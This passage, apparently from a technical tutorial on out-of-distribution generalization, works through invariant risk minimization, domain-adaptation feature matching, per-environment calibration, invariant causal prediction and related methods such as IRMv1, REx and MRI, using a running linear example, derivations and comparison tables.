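where η is the prevalence. It appears only in the intercept. Under logistic loss, then, the best heads agree on every weight except the intercept, and a developer who knows the new prevalence can correct that without labelling a single new patient. Even the uncorrected head ranks patients in the right order, although its probabilities are wrong. If the two classes have different covariance matrices, the log-odds contain a quadratic term. The linear head is then only an approximation, and its slope can move with η as well.

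Squared loss on the same data gives a different answer. With δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the best slope is

η(1 − η)S⁻¹δ / (1 + η(1 − η)δᵀS⁻¹δ).

Changing the prevalence changes the length of the squared-loss coefficient vector but not its direction. With one feature of variance 1 within each class and class means two apart, the squared-loss slope falls from 0.25 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.08 at 5%, while the logistic slope is always 2. In the running example, where the label is a number, label shift also moved the best coefficient on X2 from 20/21 to 40/41.

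### Matching the feature distribution

Many methods for adapting a model to a new environment assume that the developer has labelled data from one environment and only inputs from the other. Without labels from the second environment, the developer can't compare the best heads for the two environments, but can compare the feature distributions. These methods train the encoder to make those distributions the same while keeping the error low on the labelled data.

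Matching the feature distributions across environments does not guarantee that the best heads agree. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input, x. In the labelled environment, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. In the other, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "1 if x lies between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either environment. But if an encoder adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones, the feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in both environments, and the labels are reversed. Any yes-or-no predictor on this feature is then wrong at each value in exactly one environment, so its two error rates add up to 1.

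Under squared loss, the best slopes in the two environments are 3/2 and −3/2. Σ_e is the same in both, so all the disagreement comes from c_e. The quadrant example from Johansson and colleagues fails in the same way.

Matching feature distributions is also not necessary for the best heads to agree. In the running example, the feature X1 has variance 10 in A and 20 in B, but its best head is 1 in both. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that an encoder trained to match distributions could not keep this feature. It could not keep any other linear feature either, because the variance of aX1 + bX2 is larger in B than in A by 10(a + b)² + 10b², which is zero only if a and b are both zero.

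Matching feature distributions across environments can force errors when label frequencies differ. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, half the labels are 1 in one environment and 90% are 1 in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both, any head predicts 1 equally often in both. Its error rate in each environment is at least the difference between how often it predicts 1 and how often the label is 1, so the two error rates add up to at least 40%. A head with no errors in the first environment is therefore at most 60% accurate in the second.

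Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers imperfect matching. The two error rates add up to at least ½(d_Y − d_φ)², where d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions and d_φ is the same distance between the feature distributions, provided d_Y is at least d_φ. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound can be quite loose. It is only about 7% for label frequencies of 50% and 90% with matched features, and it is zero in their example with reversed labels, where the error rates add up to 1.

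*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a bound of this kind that better alignment means worse joint error when label frequencies differ. That is slightly too strong, because the actual error can fall while its lower bound rises. In four experiments with handwritten and street-number digits, Zhao and colleagues trained an encoder to fool a second network that guesses the environment. Accuracy in the unlabelled environment rose during the first few iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled data kept improving. The label frequencies differed between the datasets, but the experiments don't rule out other reasons for the decline.

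Johansson and colleagues object that matching is also wasteful. If the labelled data cover every input that occurs later, and p(y|x) stays the same, the data already contain what is needed to learn the right rule, however much the input frequencies differ. They show that two environments with full coverage can be further apart, by one common measure, than two without it. In their examples, training on the labelled data alone often did better than matching.

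If mean invariance holds and the feature distributions are equal, the best heads agree even when the mean is nonlinear in φ, because Σ_e and c_e are averages of φφᵀ and φE_e[Y|φ] over the features and so are the same in every environment. For example, with Y = Z³, two environments with the same s have the same best slope. Another option is to match the feature distributions within each class. If the label frequencies are also equal, Bayes' rule then gives conditional invariance. Otherwise, label shift remains, which adds a constant to the log-odds.

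### Calibration in every environment

A model that outputs probabilities is *calibrated* if 90% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.9 have the label 1, and likewise for every other probability. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose checking this separately in each environment. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind that prediction evidently relate to illness differently in the two hospitals.

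Calibration in every environment is closely related to mean invariance. If the model's output f(x) is the only feature, calibration means that E_e[Y|f] = f in every environment e. The conditional mean is then invariant and linear in f, so a linear head with weight 1 minimizes squared loss in every environment. Conversely, Wald and colleagues prove that if E_e[Y|f] is the same in every environment, some function of f is calibrated in every training environment and has squared error no higher than f's.

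Head agreement on f is a weaker requirement than calibration. Suppose a model f outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the true rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The errors average to zero, and so does their product with f, so no linear correction would improve the model even though it is wrong at all three values.

Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gives every patient the average rate of illness is perfectly calibrated in any environment with that rate. Calibration also fails under label shift, since a model calibrated in August underestimates the probability of illness in a January outbreak. Wald and colleagues exclude label shift by assuming that the environment has no direct effect on the label.

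Under stronger assumptions, calibration does rule out unstable features. Wald and colleagues consider two Gaussian classes with a fixed label frequency. Some features have the same distribution within each class in every environment, and d others have class means and covariances that vary between environments. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than 2d environments, it gives those d features zero weight. The exceptions are special combinations of environments that have probability zero under random selection.

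Two environments are not enough even for d = 1. Suppose half the labels are 1, and a stable feature and an unstable one are independent within each class. The stable feature has class means 1 apart and within-class variance 1. The unstable feature has class means 2 apart and within-class variance 3 in one hospital, and class means 1 apart and within-class variance 1 in another. If a score has class means m apart and within-class variance v, the true log-odds are m/v times the score, so the score is calibrated as log-odds when m = v. The head (1.207, 0.5) is calibrated in both hospitals, with m = v = 2.207 in the first and 1.707 in the second, even though it uses the unstable feature. Each new hospital adds one equation for the two weights, so a third usually leaves only heads that ignore that feature. Suppose the unstable feature's class means in a third hospital are 1 apart in the opposite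 direction, with within-class variance 1. For this head, m is then only 0.707 while v is 1.707, and patients given an 88% chance of illness have a true chance of about 70%.

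## Which interventions leave the best head unchanged

In the running example, an intervention can change the equation of the cause X1, the label Y or the effect X2. The noises in these equations have variances s², σ² and τ², respectively. The best head on X1 alone is 1, whatever the variances are. On X2 alone it is (s² + σ²)/(s² + σ² + τ²), and on both features it is (τ², σ²)/(σ² + τ²), as before. The table starts from environment A, where s² = σ² = 10 and τ² = 1, and shows one change at a time.

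| Change to environment A | Best head on X1 | On X2 | On X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.952 | (0.091, 0.909) |
| s² rises to 20 | 1 | 0.968 | (0.091, 0.909) |
| σ² rises to 20 | 1 | 0.968 | (0.048, 0.952) |
| τ² rises to 100 | 1 | 0.167 | (0.909, 0.091) |
| X2 becomes noise unrelated to Y | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Y becomes 2X1 + noise | 2 | 0.980 | (0.182, 0.909) |

Changing s² affects only the head that uses X2 alone, because when X1 is a feature, how widely it varies adds no information about Y. Changing σ² or τ² also changes the head that uses both features, because its two weights depend on the ratio of these variances. Only a new coefficient in Y's equation changes the head that uses X1 alone, and it changes the other two heads as well.

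### Why a head on the causes survives

The X1 column stays constant for a general reason. Let C stand for all the direct causes of Y, and write Y = f(C, N), where N is noise. The argument needs three premises:

1. The function f is the same in every environment.
2. N is independent of C and has the same distribution in every environment.
3. The features include all of C and no effects of Y.

The average label at C = c is then E[f(c, N)], which depends only on f and the distribution of N. An intervention elsewhere in the system can make the value c more or less common but can't change the average label at that value. This is mean invariance, and the same reasoning gives conditional invariance. A linear head also requires the mean to be linear in the features. Including features that are neither causes nor effects of Y doesn't change the best head, since they add no information about Y once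 C is known.

Under squared loss, the second premise can be weaker. The noise may grow or shrink as long as E[f(c, N)] stays the same, which is why the best head on X1 doesn't change when σ² does.

### Hidden causes, selection and changes to the label

Suppose a hidden variable H of variance 10 affects both the feature and the label, so that X1 = H + noise of variance s² and Y = X1 + H + noise. As in the anchor regression example, the feature is correlated with H, so the best slope on X1 is 1 + 10/(10 + s²), which is 1.5 at s² = 10 and 1.33 at s² = 20. An intervention on X1 alone can therefore change the best head, even though Y's equation stays the same. If H affected only the label, it would be part of the noise, and the best head would not change as long as H's distribution stayed the same.

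With the causal coefficient, 1, the difference Y − X1 equals H plus noise, so its distribution is still the same at both values of s². No other coefficient achieves this. Peters and colleagues propose searching for such coefficients when there may be hidden causes. Ordinary regression cannot find them, and a brute-force grid search takes time that grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

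Selection can break the argument even when the equations don't change. Suppose the noises are Gaussian and a clinic keeps a record with probability exp(−X2²/18), so that records with extreme values of X2 rarely enter the data. In environment A, this lowers the best slope on the cause, X1, from 1 to ½. The best head on both features stays at (1/11, 10/11), because the selection depends only on the effect, X2, which is already one of its inputs. If the clinic selected on X1 instead, the best head on X1 alone would not change.

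A developer can use the same reasoning to split one dataset into environments. Peters and colleagues allow a split on any variable that Y does not affect, for example one fixed before Y occurs. They split the records of 4,739 American pupils by whether the nearest four-year college was more than 10 miles away. The label was whether a pupil later obtained a bachelor's degree. Splitting on an event after graduation could have created differences like those in the clinic.

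Interventions on Y break the first or second premise. A new coefficient in Y's equation rules out a shared head on any of the three feature sets in the table. A change in σ² is milder, but it matters for methods that target something other than the mean, such as the one in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026). With Gaussian noise, the 90th percentile of Y given X1 is X1 + 4.05 in environment A and X1 + 5.73 when σ² is 20. For developers who suspect interventions on Y in a few unknown environments, Peters and colleagues suggest requiring invariance only in the rest, which means testing every sufficiently large group of environments.

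### Invariant causal prediction

The argument above goes from causes to agreement. *Invariant causal prediction* (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, uses it in the opposite direction, to find causes among measured variables:

1. For every subset of the variables, test whether one regression of Y on that subset holds in all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
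2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the variables that belong to every subset kept.

If the premises hold and the test is valid, then with probability at least 1 − α every reported variable is a direct cause. This is because the test rejects the true set of causes with probability at most α, and when that set is not rejected, the intersection of the subsets that pass the test can contain only direct causes. The guarantee therefore needs no correction for testing all 2^p subsets of the p variables. ICP also gives a confidence interval for each causal coefficient by taking the union of the intervals from all the subsets that pass.

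The running example has four subsets, counting the empty one. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on which variances differ between two environments.

| What differs | Subsets that pass | ICP reports | Passing subset with the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | Nothing | X1 and X2 |
| τ² only | Empty set; X1 | Nothing | X1 |
| s² only | X1; X1 and X2 | X1 | X1 and X2 |
| s² and τ² | X1 | X1 | X1 |
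| σ² only | None | Nothing | None |

When only τ² differs, the distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty set passes and the intersection of the passing subsets is empty. ICP has ruled out X2 as a cause but can't confirm that X1 is one. A developer who only wants a stable predictor can still use X1, the passing subset with the lowest risk.

Simulations by Peters and colleagues illustrate this caution. Across 100 scenarios, ICP kept its rate of false discoveries at or below the intended 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some scenarios. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

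Another test of invariant causal prediction (ICP) used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. ICP named eight cause-and-target pairs that could be checked against a deletion experiment. In six of them, deleting the first gene pushed the second into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. Random guesses succeed about 9% of the time, and the competing methods got one or two of eight right. ICP's success rate depended on the settings, though, and a looser cutoff for model fit gave 9 correct pairs out of 21.

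### Valid interventions and the worst case

Environments A and B from the earlier sections differ in both s² and σ², and ICP rejects all four subsets. It rejects even X1, because the errors around X1 have variance 10 in A and 20 in B. Arjovsky and colleagues give this as a reason for IRM to compare best heads instead of error distributions. In their simulations ICP found few of the causal weights, but in half of the set-ups the label's noise varied between environments, which violates ICP's assumptions.

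*Invariant Risk Minimization* defines an intervention as *valid* if the causal graph still has no cycles, the mean of the label Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of Y given those causes stays within a finite range. The variance condition keeps the worst-case risk finite, and it is unnecessary if the risk in each environment is measured against a baseline for that environment.

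They then claim that three properties of a predictor are equivalent: being invariant across all valid environments, having the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk, and predicting m(x), the average label given the direct causes.

An extreme environment shows why. Suppose an intervention sets every variable except Y to fixed values x. The label is then m(x) plus noise, so under squared loss a predictor v has risk

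(variance of the noise) + (v(x) − m(x))².

In this environment, the best prediction is m(x). Since the valid environments include one like this for every x, a shared head has to predict m(x) everywhere. A predictor that differs from m(x) at some x also has a higher worst-case risk, because the noise in that environment may be at its maximum.

The equivalence holds only for unrestricted heads. If an encoder always outputs zero, every linear head on it makes the same prediction, so all of them tie for best in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this case and rely on the ordinary training loss to exclude it. The claim also assumes that the direct causes are among the variables. Above all, it concerns every valid environment, including ones that set all the inputs to arbitrary values, but a developer has only a few environments.

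### When agreement reveals the causes

A shared best head is much weaker evidence about causes when there are few environments. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which P and R are the direct causes of Y, and Q affects Y only through R. The environments come from interventions on P and Q, which leave the relation between Q and R unchanged, so the best head on P and Q is the same in every environment. Q is a worse predictor than R, but checking whether the best head stays the same across these environments cannot distinguish them. An intervention on R's equation could, because it could change the relation between Q and R.

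Six subsets pass in this example, and some include an effect of Y. All six contain P, so ICP would correctly report P but would not choose between Q and R. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under conditions on the environments, the direct causes are the only *minimal* invariant set, meaning one that contains no smaller invariant set. The example must violate those conditions, because {P, Q} and {P, R} are both minimal.

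Peters and colleagues give sufficient conditions for ICP to recover all the direct causes of Y in a linear Gaussian model, given enough data. It is enough if, for each variable other than Y, some environment intervenes on that variable alone, and the intervention either sets it to a value other than its normal mean or changes its noise in a suitable way. One extra environment is also enough if it changes the noise of all these variables at once by independent random factors.

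The detail about the mean matters. Let Y = U + V + noise, where V = −U + noise and the noises in U and V have the same distribution. Setting either U or V to zero leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty set then passes ICP's invariance test, so ICP identifies no causes even though someone has intervened on both.

Peters and colleagues call such cases non-generic. They also show that intervening on a single direct cause of Y is generally enough to identify all the direct causes, provided that each of the others directly affects the one intervened on. Intervening on an effect of Y only shows that the effect is not a cause.

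The best head can also stay the same across environments because the variances happen to change in proportion. If s², σ² and τ² all double, none of the best heads in the first table change, including those that use X2. The risks do double, so Zhang and colleagues require a subset to have both the same coefficients and the same risk in every environment. This requirement excludes such coincidences, but it also excludes X1 whenever σ² changes.

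### Effects whose equation never changes

Discarding every effect of the label can make predictions less accurate. Suppose the running example also includes the effect X3 = Y + noise of variance 10, whose equation is the same in every environment. With σ² = 10, the best head on X1 and X3 is (½, ½), and its risk is 5, half the risk of using X1 alone. Changes to s² or to X2's equation don't affect this head or its risk.

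Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, identify which effects of Y are safe to keep. They start from the *Markov blanket* of Y, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting Y. It contains Y's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. An intervention may change the equations of some direct effects. To get the *stable blanket*, they remove these effects and everything downstream of them, then find the smallest set of remaining variables that makes the rest irrelevant for predicting Y. This set contains Y's direct causes, the direct effects that remain and the other direct causes of those effects.

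The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket when there are no interventions, and only the direct causes of Y when there are interventions on every other variable. In the running example, it is X1 and X2 if only s² changes, and X1 alone if τ² changes too. Pfister and colleagues prove that the average label given the stable blanket is the same in every environment their model allows, and that no other set with this property gives a lower squared error.

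This gain relies on their result, which requires that interventions never change Y's equation, including its noise. If the noise variance σ² rises from 10 to 20, the best head on X1 and X3 moves from (½, ½) to (⅓, ⅔), while the best head on X1 alone stays at 1. Using X3 also requires knowing that its equation is stable, which the training environments cannot show if the first intervention on X3 comes later.

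Pfister and colleagues estimate stable sets by fitting a regression on each subset, scoring it for stability and accuracy, and averaging the regressions that score well on both. They applied the method to 3,939 proteins in the livers of mice on a low-fat or high-fat diet, with one protein from the cholesterol pathway as the label. Many of the selected proteins were already known to belong to that pathway or a neighbouring one.

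They also show that ordinary training can sometimes get there without help. In one of their examples all the noises have variance 1, and a shift of variance V across environments moves X2. Pooled least squares gives the head

((1 + V)/(2 + V), 1/(2 + V)).

The weight on X2 is ½ without shifts and 0.01 at V = 98. If the training environments differ strongly enough, ERM gives the unstable effect almost no weight. An explicit stability requirement helps most when the shifts in training are milder than later ones.

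### Estimators from 2026

Testing every subset is impractical with many variables, since 30 variables have over a billion subsets. Zhang and colleagues score each subset by adding up the squared differences between environments in its coefficients and in its risk. They represent the choice of variables with zeros and ones, and write the normal equations as constraints. A solver can then discard a whole group of subsets when a lower bound on their scores shows that none of them can beat the best one found so far. If the solver stops early, it reports how far from optimal its answer could be.

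The causal test takes one variable at a time and finds the lowest score among all subsets that exclude it. If that score is too large to be chance, every invariant subset must contain the variable, so it is a direct cause. In the paper's experiments, the test found more true causes than ICP. One reason is that the faster of ICP's two tests fits a single pooled regression and compares only the means and variances of its errors across environments. In one constructed example, the best slope is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, but the pooled slope of 0.5 leaves errors with the same distribution in both. ICP's slower test, which predicts each environment from the others, would detect this difference given enough data.

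The new test controls false discoveries only as the sample grows, and its main version assumes that Y's equation is linear with constant noise and that there are no hidden common causes. The score compares coefficients directly, so it depends on the variables' units. A large difference in coefficients can also have little effect on the excess risk.

Labels are often missing for part of the data. Jia and Bradic (2026), in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, fill the gaps with predictions from another model and use the labelled examples to correct the resulting bias. Their error bounds depend on the share of missing labels and on how biased the predictions are in each environment. In experiments based on bicycle rentals, the method lowered prediction error as long as the model's bias was moderate. They assume that the mean label is the same linear function of the causes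 in every environment, but they allow the noise to vary within a limit, so X1 would qualify in A and B. They also assume that labelled and unlabelled examples within an environment follow the same distribution, which would fail if labels were missing mainly for unusual cases.

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) presents a third method, which gives each variable a probability of belonging to Y's equation. In its model, each variable has one of two roles: it either has a single coefficient in the equation for Y, shared by all environments, or depends on Y through a separate coefficient in each environment. In the running example, the paper's sufficient conditions for telling the roles apart reduce to s² and τ² both changing. The conditions also assume linear Gaussian equations and causes that are independent of one another. The prior settings can bias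 the result towards either role, and this effect is stronger with many environments.

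## Training an encoder so that one head is best everywhere

The estimators above choose among variables that someone has already measured, whereas IRM learns its features. Arjovsky and colleagues write it as a constrained problem, where R_e(w, φ) is the risk of the score wᵀφ(x) in environment e:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w, φ) over φ and w, subject to: w minimises R_e(·, φ) in every training environment e.

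The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. In the running example, an encoder could keep X1, X2, both or neither. The best heads for environments A and B match only if the encoder keeps X1 alone or keeps nothing. Both options satisfy the constraint, but IRM keeps X1 because the total risk is 10 + 20 = 30 with X1 and 20 + 40 = 60 with nothing.

We can check four encoders by hand, but a neural network can represent infinitely many, and every small change to the encoder φ changes the best head for each environment. An exact method would have to refit all the heads after each training step and calculate how the next step would change them. IRMv1 avoids this by replacing the constraint that one head be best in every environment with a penalty whose gradient is easy to compute.

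### Measuring how far a head is from the best one

A penalised version minimises the sum of R_e(w, φ) + λD_e(w, φ) over the training environments. D_e is zero when w is a best head in e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The obvious choice for D_e is the squared distance ‖w − w_e‖².

Arjovsky and colleagues show what goes wrong with it, using the features (X1, cX2) and the shared head (1, 0). The number c controls how much of X2 the encoder lets through, so the right answer is c = 0. In environment A the best head on X1 and X2 is (1/11, 10/11). Multiplying X2 by c divides its weight by c, so the best head becomes (1/11, 10/(11c)), and its squared distance from (1, 0) is

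(100/121)(1 + 1/c²).

This penalty grows without limit as c approaches zero, but it drops to zero at c = 0 because the features no longer include X2 and (1, 0) is now a best head. Gradient training would therefore push c away from zero, the correct value.

As c grows, the part of the distance from X2 vanishes. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the whole penalty approaches zero, but by the formula it levels off at 100/121, or about 0.83, because c does not rescale X1. If an encoder multiplies both features by a large number, the whole distance does approach zero, yet the best heads still make the same predictions.

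The matrix inverse in w_e = Σ_e⁻¹c_e causes the trouble. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the inverse by measuring how far w is from satisfying the normal equations, using the squared error ‖Σ_e w − c_e‖². In environment A this error is 100c², which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

| c | Squared distance between heads | Excess risk of (1, 0) | Squared violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|---|
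| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 9.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 9.09 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 9.09 | 10,000 |

With u = w − w_e, the three measures are uᵀu, uᵀΣ_e u and uᵀΣ_e²u, so each one has one more factor of Σ_e than the one before. Developers care about excess risk, but it can't guide training here because it has the same value for every c except zero. The violation of the normal equations does give a useful gradient, but its size is a poor measure of harm. At c = 0.01 it is only 0.01, while the excess risk is still 9.09.

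### Why the head can be fixed

The new penalty has a flaw, because rescaling can bring it arbitrarily close to zero for any encoder, including the one ERM would have found. Multiplying every feature by a small number γ and dividing the head by γ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies Σ_e w − c_e by γ.

Arjovsky and colleagues close this loophole by fixing the head and training only the encoder. Fixing a linear head loses no generality, because an invertible linear map can turn any nonzero head into any other nonzero vector, and the encoder can absorb the inverse of that map. So they only need to search for encoders whose best head is one chosen vector in every environment.

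That vector could even be (1, 0, …, 0), in which case the score is just the first feature and the others do nothing. This looks like a severe restriction, but their Theorem 4 shows that it isn't one for linear encoders. Write φ(x) = Φx for a matrix Φ. Encoder and head together then amount to a single vector v = Φᵀw, with score vᵀx. Suppose that each risk R_e(v) is convex and differentiable. The theorem states that v can be split into an encoder Φ and a head that is best in every environment if and only if

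vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e.

One direction of the proof fixes Φ and varies the head, which gives a subspace of predictors that contains v. If v has the lowest risk in that subspace, the gradient of the risk at v is perpendicular to the whole subspace, and so to v itself. The converse uses the encoder whose only feature is vᵀx. Varying its head gives only multiples of v, and the condition makes the slope of the risk along that line zero at v. Since the risk is convex, v minimizes it on the line, and the head that gives v is the number 1.

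In the running example, the gradient at v = (1, 0) is (0, −20) in A and (0, −40) in B. Both are perpendicular to v, so the condition holds, although a head that could also use X2 would have lower risk. At the ERM solution (1/16, 15/16), vᵀ∇R_e(v) is 0.59 in A and −0.59 in B, so scaling the output down slightly would lower the risk in A, and scaling it up slightly would lower the risk in B.

Under squared loss, each environment's condition describes an ellipse, or an ellipsoid with more than two inputs, that passes through zero and that environment's own best head. The ellipses for A and B meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 0). In general, the intersection can have several separate pieces, so the result can depend on where training starts.

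### The penalty and one training step

With the head fixed at 1, φ(x) is a single number, and under squared loss the violation of the normal equation is E_e[φ²] − E_e[φY]. This is half the derivative of R_e(w·φ) with respect to w at w = 1. The derivative also makes sense for other convex losses, which gives the final form, IRMv1:

minimise over φ: Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

For logistic loss the derivative is E_e[(p − Y)φ], where p is the predicted probability. If φ has several outputs, such as one per class, the same factor of 1 multiplies all of them. In this form φ is the entire predictor, and the head is used only to compute the penalty.

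Estimating the penalty from a small batch needs some care, because squaring a noisy gradient overstates the true square by the variance of the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two independent batches instead, which gives the right value on average. One training step looks like this:

```
total = 0
for each training environment e:
    draw two independent batches, B1 and B2, from e
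    risk = average loss of φ(x) over both batches
    g1 = derivative of the average loss of w·φ(x) on B1, at w = 1
    g2 = the same derivative on B2
    total = total + risk + λ · g1 · g2
change the parameters of φ by one gradient step on total
```

The step never updates w. It does have to differentiate g1 and g2 with respect to the encoder's parameters, so it uses second derivatives.

Fixing the head does not stop the encoder from shrinking its output. An output of zero has zero penalty, and only the risk term counts against it. Take A and B with λ = 1, and suppose that the encoder outputs aX1. The IRMv1 objective is then

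30 + (1 − a)²(30 + 2000a²).

Its lowest point is at a = 1, as it should be, but it has a second dip at about a = 0.016. Gradient descent with small steps ends up in the second dip whenever a starts between that dip and about 0.48. The layers of a neural network can still rescale one another's features, because the penalty depends only on the final output.

Several steps are exact only for linear heads. If w satisfies the normal equations, it is the best head under squared loss, but only among linear heads. Swapping one nonzero head for another also relies on linearity, and Theorem 4 needs a linear encoder as well. When φ is a neural network, the penalty checks only whether multiplying the output by a constant would lower the risk in each environment. Under squared loss, the model in the calibration discussion that was wrong at all three of its output values passes this check.

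Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to rule out most such cases but left open whether some misleading predictors would survive both terms. Kamath and colleagues showed that some do, using an example with two yes-or-no features.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the running example, with ten causes and ten effects. Some versions had hidden common causes or mixed the inputs together. In all eight set-ups IRMv1 estimated the weights most accurately, usually with errors orders of magnitude below those of ERM.

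Their better-known test, Colored MNIST, uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built each example in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flip the label with probability 0.25.
2. Copy the label to a colour code and flip the code with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
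3. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. The accuracy for each method is an average over ten training runs of a small neural network.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
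|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour. Its training accuracy was 87.4%, but no single rule could exceed 85% on fresh images from the two training environments, so the network probably also memorised some of the flipped labels. IRMv1 had much lower training accuracy but far higher test accuracy, though still six points below the greyscale model. The same IRMv1 output still corresponded to somewhat different label probabilities in different environments, especially at extreme scores. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few examples in that range to detect the difference.

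The experiment shows that the penalty can make a network ignore a feature without being told which one to ignore. The case is also very favourable, because the relation between shape and label never changes and the colour's reliability clearly differs between the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching the feature distributions within each class could in principle work equally well here, because the digits and label frequencies are the same in every environment.

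Lopez-Paz, who co-authored IRM, writes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited". He points to the difficulty of the two-level problem, which led to approximations such as IRMv1, and to how little information a single label carries about the mechanism behind it.

### Other ways to state the constraint

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the aim of IRM but not its constraint. It gives each environment its own head and uses the average of these heads for every prediction. The training algorithm adjusts the heads in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. Training has reached a Nash equilibrium when no change to a single head would lower the risk in that head's environment.

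At an equilibrium, the average head is best in every environment. Changing one environment's head can move the average anywhere, so if a better average existed for that environment, training would not have stopped. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria match IRM's shared predictors exactly, provided that sums and multiples of allowed heads are also allowed. Linear heads satisfy this condition, and so do ReLU networks of arbitrary depth. Ahuja and colleagues also report accuracy similar to or better than IRMv1's, with much less variation between runs.

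If the best heads differ, there is no equilibrium. With X2 as the only feature, the average alternates between 0.952, the best value for A, and 0.976, the best for B. A's own head falls by about 0.046 per round and B's rises by the same amount, without end. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that training the heads on the raw input works as well as using any invertible encoder. But an invertible encoder can't discard X2, so training on the raw input has no equilibrium in the running example either.

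Risk extrapolation (REx) compares risks across environments instead of heads. Its variant V-REx minimizes the average risk plus λ times the variance of the risks R_e across environments. As λ grows, this penalty approaches a constraint that the predictor have the same risk in every environment.

Under squared loss, IRMv1 requires only E_e[(f − Y)f] = 0. The calibration penalty of Wald and colleagues enforces the stronger condition E_e[Y|f] = f, so it has to compare the average label with f at each value of f. In the running example with Gaussian noise, the two conditions are equivalent because the average label given f is always a multiple of f.

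*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes MRI, short for "Mirror Reflected IRM". IRM keeps the average label for a given output the same across environments, whereas MRI keeps the average output for a given label the same. The practical version of MRI requires only that the average product of output and label, E_e[fY], be equal in all environments.

Huh and Baidya object that IRMv1's condition, E_e[fY] = E_e[f²] under squared loss, equates two quantities that both vary between environments, so it doesn't require anything to stay constant. The MRI condition compares environments directly. For a linear predictor it is linear in the weights, so with a convex loss every local minimum of the training problem is global. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes all unstable features if there are more training environments than such features and the environments differ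 enough. In their smallest example, IRMv1 has four solutions, and one that uses the unstable feature has a lower training loss than the stable one. However, MRI assumes that the labels have the same distribution in every environment.

The running example shows how much these choices matter. For each constraint, the table gives the pair (a, b) with the lowest total risk among predictors aX1 + bX2 that satisfy the constraint exactly, assuming unlimited data. Unless the first column specifies different settings, s² = σ² = 10, τ² = 1 and X2 = Y + noise.

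| What differs between the two training environments | ERM | IRM | Equal risks (REx) | Equal E_e[fY] (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s² and σ² are both 10, then both 20 | (0.06, 0.94) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| τ² is 1, then 100 | (0.83, 0.17) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.83, 0.17) |
| X2 is Y + noise, then 2Y + noise | (0.21, 0.53) | (1, 0) or (−0.76, 0.59) | (0.24, 0.59) | (1, 0) |

In the top row, which compares A and B, requiring equal risks selects X2 alone, because its noise is the same in both environments while the noise around X1 doubles. MRI returns a predictor that is always zero, but its assumption fails here because the variance of the label differs between the environments. When only τ² changes, MRI has no effect, because extra noise doesn't change the average of X2 for each label. In the bottom row, MRI finds the cause, while IRM has two solutions with the same total risk of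 20. A third environment with X2 = 3Y + noise would leave (1, 0) as the only solution under both IRM and equal risks. Choosing among these methods therefore requires some idea of what varies between environments, which the methods were partly meant to reveal.

### Penalising the distance after all

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, return to the squared distance between best heads. They predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours from patient records. They fit a best linear head for each hospital on the encoder's features, and their objective includes the sum of ‖w_e − w_e′‖² over pairs of hospitals. It also includes an adversarial term that trains the encoder to hide which hospital a record came from.

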